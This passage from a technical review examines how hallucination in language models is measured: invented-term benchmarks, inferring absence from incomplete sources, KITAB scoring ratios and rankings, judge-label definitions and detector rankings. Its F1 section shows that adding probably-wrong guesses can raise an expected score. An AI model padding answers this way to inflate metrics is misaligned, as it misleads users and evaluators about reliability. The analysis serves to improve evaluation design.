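Each question asks whether a thing exists, what it means, or when and where it originated or took place. The hallucination rate is the share of responses in which the model answers as if the thing were real, without enough caution. Gemini 2.5 Flash judges the responses. The table shows rates in percent for about 1,000 technical terms and 1,200 names of events, works and places.

| Model | Terms: "Does it exist?" | Terms: "What does it mean?" | Names: "Does it exist?" | Names: "What is it?" |
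|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 8B | 4.9 | 9.1 | 4.0 | 15.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14.3 | 26.4 | 7.4 | 7.9 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 33.3 | 87.3 | 47.5 | 86.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.3 | 33.2 | 10.4 | 31.7 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 6.3 | 41.6 | 9.0 | 30.8 |

All five models did better when the question left open whether the thing existed. Gemini 3.6 Flash accepted only 6.3 percent of the invented terms when asked whether they were real, but explained 41.6 percent of them when asked what they meant. Gemma 3 12B placed the invented "Delta Air train crash" in North Tarrytown, New York, when asked where it happened. Larger models were not always more reliable. Llama 3.3 70B explained about half of the invented terms, almost twice as many as Llama 3.1 8B.

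A low rate can mean that a model is cautious about everything. Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 3 8B had some of the lowest rates, but they also tended to decline more questions about common, real things. Jung and Gonen read 64 responses in which a model had declined to answer, and 11 of them still contained false or invented claims about something else.

Across combinations of model, question type and kind of name, the rate at which models declined to answer about invented things correlated at 0.78 with the rate for rare real things, but at only 0.31 with the rate for common things. A model that readily describes invented festivals may therefore also be a risky source on little-known real ones.

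But Jung and Gonen did not test lists, where the model supplies the names itself. A model could refuse to describe the "Battle for Wagner" and still invent a battle when asked for a list of them. It might also be worse at recognising its own inventions. Models were somewhat more likely to accept names to which a language model assigned a high probability, and the names a model writes are usually ones to which it assigns a high probability. PhantomBench's rates therefore can't be used to estimate the share of fabricated items in a list. They were also measured without web search, which often helped commercial chatbots recognise that a name was invented.

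### When a missing item justifies "no"

Both the historical lists and the simulated documents let an evaluator count an item as an error if it is missing from them. Min, Edemacu and colleagues (2026), in *When Absence Is Evidence*, say this is justified only when the source is complete and covers everything the question asks about. Suppose someone asks whether any paper at a conference had a certain phrase in its title. If the phrase is missing from the full conference index, the answer is "no". If it is missing from the top 20 search results, the answer is "unknown". The answer is also "unknown" if the source is a complete index of only the main track, because the paper could have appeared in another track.

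By this rule, KITAB's reference list justifies a "no" in the with-context condition but not when the model answers from memory. A ListQA table justifies a "no" only if it includes every item that fits the question.

Min, Edemacu and colleagues tested whether language models apply the rule. They wrote 2,500 pairs of examples that differed only in how they described the source of the listed facts. One pair attributed the same three paper titles to the "master index" of an invented conference in one example and to its "highlights digest" in the other. The question always asked about an item that was not listed, so the right answer was "no" if the source was complete and "unknown" if it was not.

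The table compares a plain prompt with one that states the rule and asks the model to reason step by step. A wrong "no" means the model took an inadequate source as proof of absence. The figures are percentages.

| Model | Prompt | Wrong "no" | Wrong "unknown" | Both answers in a pair right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | plain | 37.2 | 21.6 | 42.8 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | rule and reasoning | 27.9 | 4.4 | 68.1 |
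| Claude Haiku 4.5 | plain | 40.8 | 11.8 | 47.6 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | rule and reasoning | 12.4 | 7.8 | 79.8 |
| Gemma-4-12B | plain | 76.0 | 0.9 | 23.2 |
| Gemma-4-12B | rule and reasoning | 24.8 | 4.9 | 70.9 |

The models had the most trouble when only the name of the source indicated that it was partial, as with the "highlights digest". Even with the rule and step-by-step reasoning, they correctly answered "unknown" for only 7 to 22 percent of these sources. Answering "no" on the basis of a highlights digest is a mistake, because such a digest is plainly partial. Some of the labels for complete sources are debatable, since a careful reader might not trust a "master index" to list every paper.

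Stating the rule sometimes made the models' answers worse with real documents. In one test, the models saw only some of the titles from two collections of conference papers. Claude Haiku 4.5 correctly answered "unknown" 20.3 percent of the time with the plain prompt, but 3.0 percent of the time when the prompt stated the rule without asking for reasoning. The same change led Qwen3.5-9B to answer "unknown" every time, even when it had the complete lists.

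These three models were fairly small, and they were answering questions, not judging another model's list. A stronger judge may do better. But a judge faces the same decision when it gets an incomplete reference list or a few search results, as the judges of GPTKB did. In the earlier example of 1,000 items, the checker labelled 180 fabricated and 120 unresolved. Claude Haiku's error rate with the plain prompt was 40.8 percent. If a judge wrongly rejected that share of the unresolved items, it would add 49 to the 180, raising the reported fabricated share from 18 to about 23 percent without any new evidence.

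If an evaluator records in advance what each reference list covers, the judge only has to decide whether two names refer to the same thing. When an item has no match, the scoring program counts it as wrong if the list covers the whole question. Otherwise, the program sends the item for a search or leaves it unresolved.

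## How scoring choices change conclusions about hallucination

Pall's rescoring changed the ranking of models by changing which answers counted as correct. Rankings can also change when every label stays the same, because they depend on what the evaluator divides by and how they weigh wrong items against omissions.

### Leaving out titles without a match

KITAB's satisfied fraction divides the correct books by all the titles in an answer. That suits a user who wants to know how much of a list to trust. An evaluator who wants to know how well a model applies a constraint could leave out the irrelevant titles, because the program never checks them against it:

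satisfied share of matched books = satisfied fraction / (satisfied fraction + unsatisfied fraction)

The two measures lead to opposite conclusions about whether GPT-4 benefits from the self-context prompt, which asks a model to list all the author's books before selecting from them. In Abdin and colleagues' results, the prompt lowered GPT-4's satisfied fraction from 0.51 to 0.49. Among the author's own books, however, the satisfied share rose from about 68 percent (0.51/0.75) to about 72 percent (0.49/0.68). More of GPT-4's answers had no match, but a larger share of the matched books met the constraint. For GPT-3.5, both measures fell, the second from 55 to 46 percent.

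These shares are ratios of averages, which can differ from the average share per question. Suppose one answer has one correct book and nine irrelevant titles, and another has five correct books and five that break the constraint. The average satisfied fraction is 0.30 and the average unsatisfied fraction is 0.25, so the ratio is 0.30/0.55, or 55 percent. Calculated separately, the two answers' shares are 100 and 50 percent, which average 75 percent. Recalculating from the individual answers could therefore shrink or eliminate GPT-4's four-point gain.

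The drop in GPT-4's satisfied fraction also depends on the mix of questions. Self-context raised the fraction for five of the eight types of constraint. The fraction fell most for questions about titles containing a city name, from 0.77 to 0.38, while the irrelevant fraction for those questions rose from 0.12 to 0.46. Only 611 of the 8,239 questions are of this type, but without them the overall satisfied fraction would have been about the same with self-context as without it.

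### Four models in a different order

The same recalculation reverses a ranking in the 2024 evaluation by Balachandran and colleagues. The table shows results for four of their nine models when they answered, from memory, questions with one constraint. The shares among matched books and the F1 scores are new calculations from the published averages. All figures are percentages.

| Model | Irrelevant | Satisfied, all titles | Satisfied, matched books | Completeness | F1 |
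|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 20.5 | 50.5 | 63.5 | 18.7 | 27.3 |
| GPT-4o | 20.6 | 53.7 | 67.6 | 20.3 | 29.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 22.4 | 55.3 | 71.4 | 20.6 | 30.0 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 24.5 | 54.9 | 72.8 | 16.8 | 25.7 |

Of the four models, Claude 3 Opus has the lowest irrelevant fraction and Llama 3.1 405B the highest. Ranking them by satisfied fraction among matched books exactly reverses the order, putting Llama 3.1 405B first and Claude 3 Opus last. Llama 3 70B has the highest irrelevant fraction of all nine models, but its satisfied fraction among matched books is 64.3 percent, slightly above that of Claude 3 Opus.

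Some gaps between models are too small to support a ranking. When Balachandran's team ran KITAB twice, the overall scores differed by up to half a percentage point. That is more than the gap in irrelevance between Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4o, or the gap in the satisfied fraction between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B. The nine-point gap between Llama and Claude 3 Opus among matched books is much larger than that variation.

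A model can reach a high share among matched books by naming only an author's most famous books, whose dates it knows, so a high share doesn't necessarily mean that it is better at applying constraints. Llama's low completeness fits that explanation, although its strong results with the books in the prompt suggest that it was also good at selecting. F1, which combines the satisfied fraction with completeness, puts Llama last of the four models. The older GPT-4 beats all four with an F1 of 31.2 percent.

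With two constraints, the conflict appears in the published scores without recalculation. Llama 3.1 405B had both the highest irrelevant fraction of the four models (30.0 percent) and the highest satisfied fraction (43.5 percent). Balachandran and colleagues report both results, crediting GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet with better factuality and Llama with better use of constraints. They also write that these three models had the highest completeness, but in their results GPT-4 had the highest, with both one and two constraints.

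### Little-known authors and missing records

Both KITAB studies found that the irrelevant fraction is highest for authors with few Wikidata sitelinks. Abdin and colleagues call the drop for better-known authors a "phase transition" and conjecture that models memorise an author's work only after seeing the author a number of times in training. But gaps in Open Library's records of little-known authors could also raise the fraction, even if the model made no more mistakes about them than about well-known authors.

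The selection of authors for KITAB shows that Open Library can list few of an author's books. Of the 1,505 authors with at least ten works in Wikidata, Abdin's team excluded 906 because Open Library had fewer than five usable books for each. Some had probably published little in English. An author with dozens of works could still enter the benchmark with only five on record, but the published data don't show whether this happened more often to little-known authors.

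The manual check found missing books in 10 of 200 questions for GPT-4, but it doesn't settle the question either, because Abdin and colleagues don't break the result down by popularity. Suppose 50 of the 200 questions were about authors with up to 10 sitelinks, and all ten affected questions were among them. Missing books could then raise the irrelevant fraction for that group by as much as 20 percentage points without affecting the other groups. The real effect would probably be much smaller, but the overall limit of 5 points doesn't rule out a sizeable gap between groups.

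Completeness provides some evidence that models really know less about obscure authors. It covers only books in the catalogue, so a missing record can't count as an omission. Balachandran and colleagues found lower completeness for the least-known authors, but Abdin's team saw no clear link between popularity and completeness for GPT-4. Well-known authors may have more books to name, which could hide such a link.

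Comparisons between models are somewhat more reliable because every model is scored against the same incomplete reference. For authors with up to 10 sitelinks, Llama 3.1 405B's irrelevant fraction was about five percentage points higher than GPT-4o's. But a model that recalls more obscure books may also name more books that are missing from the reference.

An evaluator could separate the two causes by auditing the irrelevant titles in each popularity group. Suppose 45 percent of titles are irrelevant for little-known authors and 20 percent for famous ones. If the audit finds that 30 percent of the first group's irrelevant titles and 5 percent of the second group's are real books by the author, the corrected fractions are 31.5 and 19 percent. The gap would shrink from 25 to 12.5 percentage points, so half of it would come from the catalogue.

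### When F1 rewards a guess

F1 lowers the score for wrong items, but a model can still raise its expected score by adding items that are probably wrong. Let D be the number of correct items in an answer, N the number of items listed and S the number in the reference list. Precision is D/N and recall is D/S, so their harmonic mean is:

F1 = 2 / (N/D + S/D) = 2D / (N + S)

Suppose the model adds an item that has probability p of being a correct answer it hasn't already given. The expected score becomes 2(D + p) / (N + S + 1), which is higher than before if:

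(D + p)(N + S) > D(N + S + 1)

Subtracting D(N + S) from both sides leaves p(N + S) > D, so the guess pays if:

p > D / (N + S) = F1 / 2

If a model lists five items for a question with five correct answers and gets two right, its F1 is 0.40. One more correct item would raise the score to 6/11, or 0.55, and one more wrong item would lower it to 4/11, or 0.36. The possible gain is four times the possible loss, so adding a guess raises the expected F1 if the guess has more than a 20 percent chance of being right.

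GPT-5.4's average F1 in the ListQA tests by Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran was about 0.36. At that score, adding an item raises the expected F1 if the item has more than an 18 percent chance of being right. A guess with a 19 percent chance therefore helps, even though it will be wrong about four times in five. The threshold varies by question because the benchmark calculates F1 for each question and then averages the scores. Any guess with a chance of being right raises the expected score of a list that has no correct items yet, while no addition can improve a list that is already perfect.

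Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014), in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score*, prove a general version of this result for programs that assign labels. If a program's probabilities are accurate, it gets the highest F1 by accepting every label whose probability is at least half the best achievable F1. Since F1 can't exceed 1, the threshold never exceeds 50 percent. They also show that the decision about one label depends on the others. A label with a 10 percent probability is worth including if it is the best candidate, but not if there are many candidates with a probability of 50 percent, because the best F1 is then about 2/3 and the threshold about 1/3.

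If a program can't tell the candidates apart at all, it scores best by accepting all of them. In the running example, a model that listed all ten of the novelist's recorded books, ignoring the date range, would get an F1 of 8/14, or 0.57. The model that tried to apply the range got 0.43 under ListQA's rules.

A model can get a higher F1 score even when a larger share of its items is wrong. Suppose a question has five correct answers, and one model lists two items, one of them right. Its F1 is 2/7, or 0.29, and half of its items are wrong. A second model lists the same two items plus three guesses, each with a 20 percent chance of being right. Its expected F1 is 3.2/10, or 0.32, but on average 68 percent of its items are wrong.

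### Charging for wrong items

A scoring rule can discourage guessing by subtracting points for wrong answers. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026), a study of systems that search documents before answering, gives one point for a correct answer, subtracts k points for a wrong one and gives zero for declining to answer. A system with probability p of being right can expect p − k(1 − p) points if it answers, which is at least as good as declining when p is at least k/(k + 1). The study sets k at 4, so a system should answer only if its probability of being right is at least 80 percent.

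An evaluator could apply the same rule to each item in a list. An extra item would then raise the expected score if its chance of being right is above the threshold. The table compares this rule with other ways of scoring.

| Score | Threshold for adding an item |
|---|---|
| Completeness alone | 0% |
| F1, currently 0.36 | 18% |
| F1, currently 0.80 | 40% |
| Satisfied fraction, currently 0.51 | 51% |
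| One point off for a wrong item | 50% |
| Four points off for a wrong item | 80% |
| Nine points off for a wrong item | 90% |

When a list is scored by its satisfied fraction, adding an item lowers the expected score if that item is less likely to be right than the average item already listed. A model optimized only for this score would therefore stop after the item it was most confident in. With a fixed penalty, it would keep adding items as long as its confidence in each one was above a set threshold.

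A heavy penalty also increases the effect of errors in the reference list. Book S in the running example, a correct answer missing from the reference, would lose the model four points instead of earning it one. If the reference lacks one correct item in ten, an item with probability p of being right has only a 0.9p chance of being scored as right, so the model would have to be 89 percent sure of an item before listing it, instead of 80 percent.

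Models can adjust to a penalty for wrong answers only if they are told about it. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proposes stating the required confidence in the test's instructions, and suggests thresholds of 50, 75 and 90 percent with penalties of 1, 2 and 9 points. The middle penalty should be 3, since a penalty of 2 corresponds to a threshold of 67 percent. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* applies the penalty afterwards, without telling the systems, to measure how readily they decline to answer in normal use. Its results don't show how the systems would behave if they were told the penalty.

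### Absent from the reference or contradicted by it

Every score above also depends on which items the evaluator counts as errors. Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, compare two definitions that benchmarks for short answers often confuse:

- Under reference faithfulness, an answer is a hallucination if it contains any claim that the reference answer doesn't support.
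- Under factual correctness, an answer is a hallucination only if it contains a claim that the reference contradicts or a specific claim that is false.

Suppose the reference answer to a question about the colour of a clear sky is "blue". An answer that adds that this shade is called cerulean is a hallucination under the first definition but not the second. If the question is about the capital of France, an answer that gives Paris but says the city was founded in 1887 is a hallucination under both.

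Valjakka's team took 300 questions from three existing datasets and collected answers from three small models. One person labelled all 900 answers for factual correctness, using outside sources where the reference wasn't enough. A second person labelled 300 of them and agreed with the first on 90.3 percent. The team then had language models judge the same answers, with one prompt for each definition. The table shows the resulting hallucination rates in percent, calculated from the human labels and the judges' error counts.

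| Source of the labels | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human annotator | 38.0 | 44.7 | 51.0 |
| GPT-5.4, faithfulness prompt | 79.3 | 81.0 | 99.0 |
| GPT-5.4, factual prompt | 37.7 | 47.0 | 58.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, faithfulness prompt | 44.7 | 48.3 | 54.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, factual prompt | 35.7 | 44.3 | 52.3 |
| ROUGE-L | 31.3 | 30.3 | 28.0 |

With the faithfulness prompt, GPT-5.4 labelled 297 of Mistral's 300 answers as hallucinations. It may have followed the instruction literally, since a full sentence nearly always contains something that a reference answer of a few words lacks. Claude Opus 4.7's labels were much closer to the human labels with the same prompt. With the factual prompt, both judges labelled fewer answers as hallucinations, and their results were closer together.

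The factual prompt was also longer and more structured, so Valjakka and colleagues tested short and structured versions of both definitions with GPT-5-mini. The short faithfulness prompt wrongly flagged 266 answers, while the short factual prompt wrongly flagged 60. Adding structure to the factual prompt made little difference, which suggests that the definition caused most of the improvement. A clear definition wasn't enough for every judge. Llama-3-8B passed all six simple tests of the factual rule but missed 117 of the 153 hallucinations in Mistral's answers.

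According to the human labels, Mistral hallucinated most of the three models and Gemma least. Scoring with ROUGE-L, which measures how much of the reference's wording an answer shares, reversed that order, even though the researchers had tuned its threshold for each model to agree with the human labels.

### Rankings of hallucination detectors

Labels also affect which method of detecting hallucinations looks best. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) compares six detectors using two sets of labels for the same answers, one from ROUGE-L with a fixed threshold of 0.3 and the other from GPT-4o mini as a judge. Each score below is the probability that a detector rates a hallucinated answer from Llama 3.1 8B as riskier than a correct one, averaged over three datasets. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance. Ranks among the six detectors are in brackets.

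| Detector | What it measures | ROUGE-L labels | Judge's labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| eRank | the dimensionality of the model's internal representations | 0.765 (1) | 0.638 (4) |
| Eigenscore | how consistent those representations are across answers | 0.763 (2) | 0.686 (3) |
| Semantic entropy | how much repeated answers differ in meaning | 0.751 (3) | 0.760 (1) |
| Perplexity | how improbable the model's own wording was to it | 0.715 (4) | 0.725 (2) |

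A researcher using the ROUGE-L labels would choose eRank, and one using the judge's labels would choose semantic entropy. The changes for single datasets can be larger. For Mistral's answers to one set of questions, perplexity scored 0.852 with the ROUGE-L labels and 0.584 with the judge's.

Answer length explains part of this. If a 20-word answer contains both words of a two-word reference, its ROUGE-L score is 2 × 2/(20 + 2), or 0.18. This is below the 0.3 threshold, so a correct answer counts as a hallucination because it is long. Detectors that respond to length then appear to detect hallucinations, and *The Illusion of Progress* found that simple measures of length could rival more complex methods. People also checked 200 answers, chosen to include many that ROUGE-L and the judge labeled differently. Only 40 percent of the answers ROUGE-L flagged were wrong, compared with 74 percent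 of those the judge flagged.

In the study by Valjakka and colleagues, ROUGE-L instead missed many hallucinations. Their tuned thresholds were typically between 0.03 and 0.07, far below 0.3. ROUGE-L can therefore make hallucination look more or less common than it is, depending on the threshold.

### Applying the two definitions to lists

A reference answer can expose more errors when a question has one answer than when it asks for a list. "Lyon" contradicts "Paris" as the capital of France, but an extra title in a bibliography doesn't contradict the titles in the reference list. For a judge that has only that list, the faithfulness definition therefore becomes the closed-world reading, which wrongly rejects book S in the running example. The factual definition becomes the open-world reading, which lets the invented title T through.

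To score lists, the judge needs to search as well as use a different prompt. The annotators in Valjakka's study had to label every answer as either a hallucination or not, but a list benchmark also needs an "unresolved" label for titles that a search can't show to be real or fabricated.
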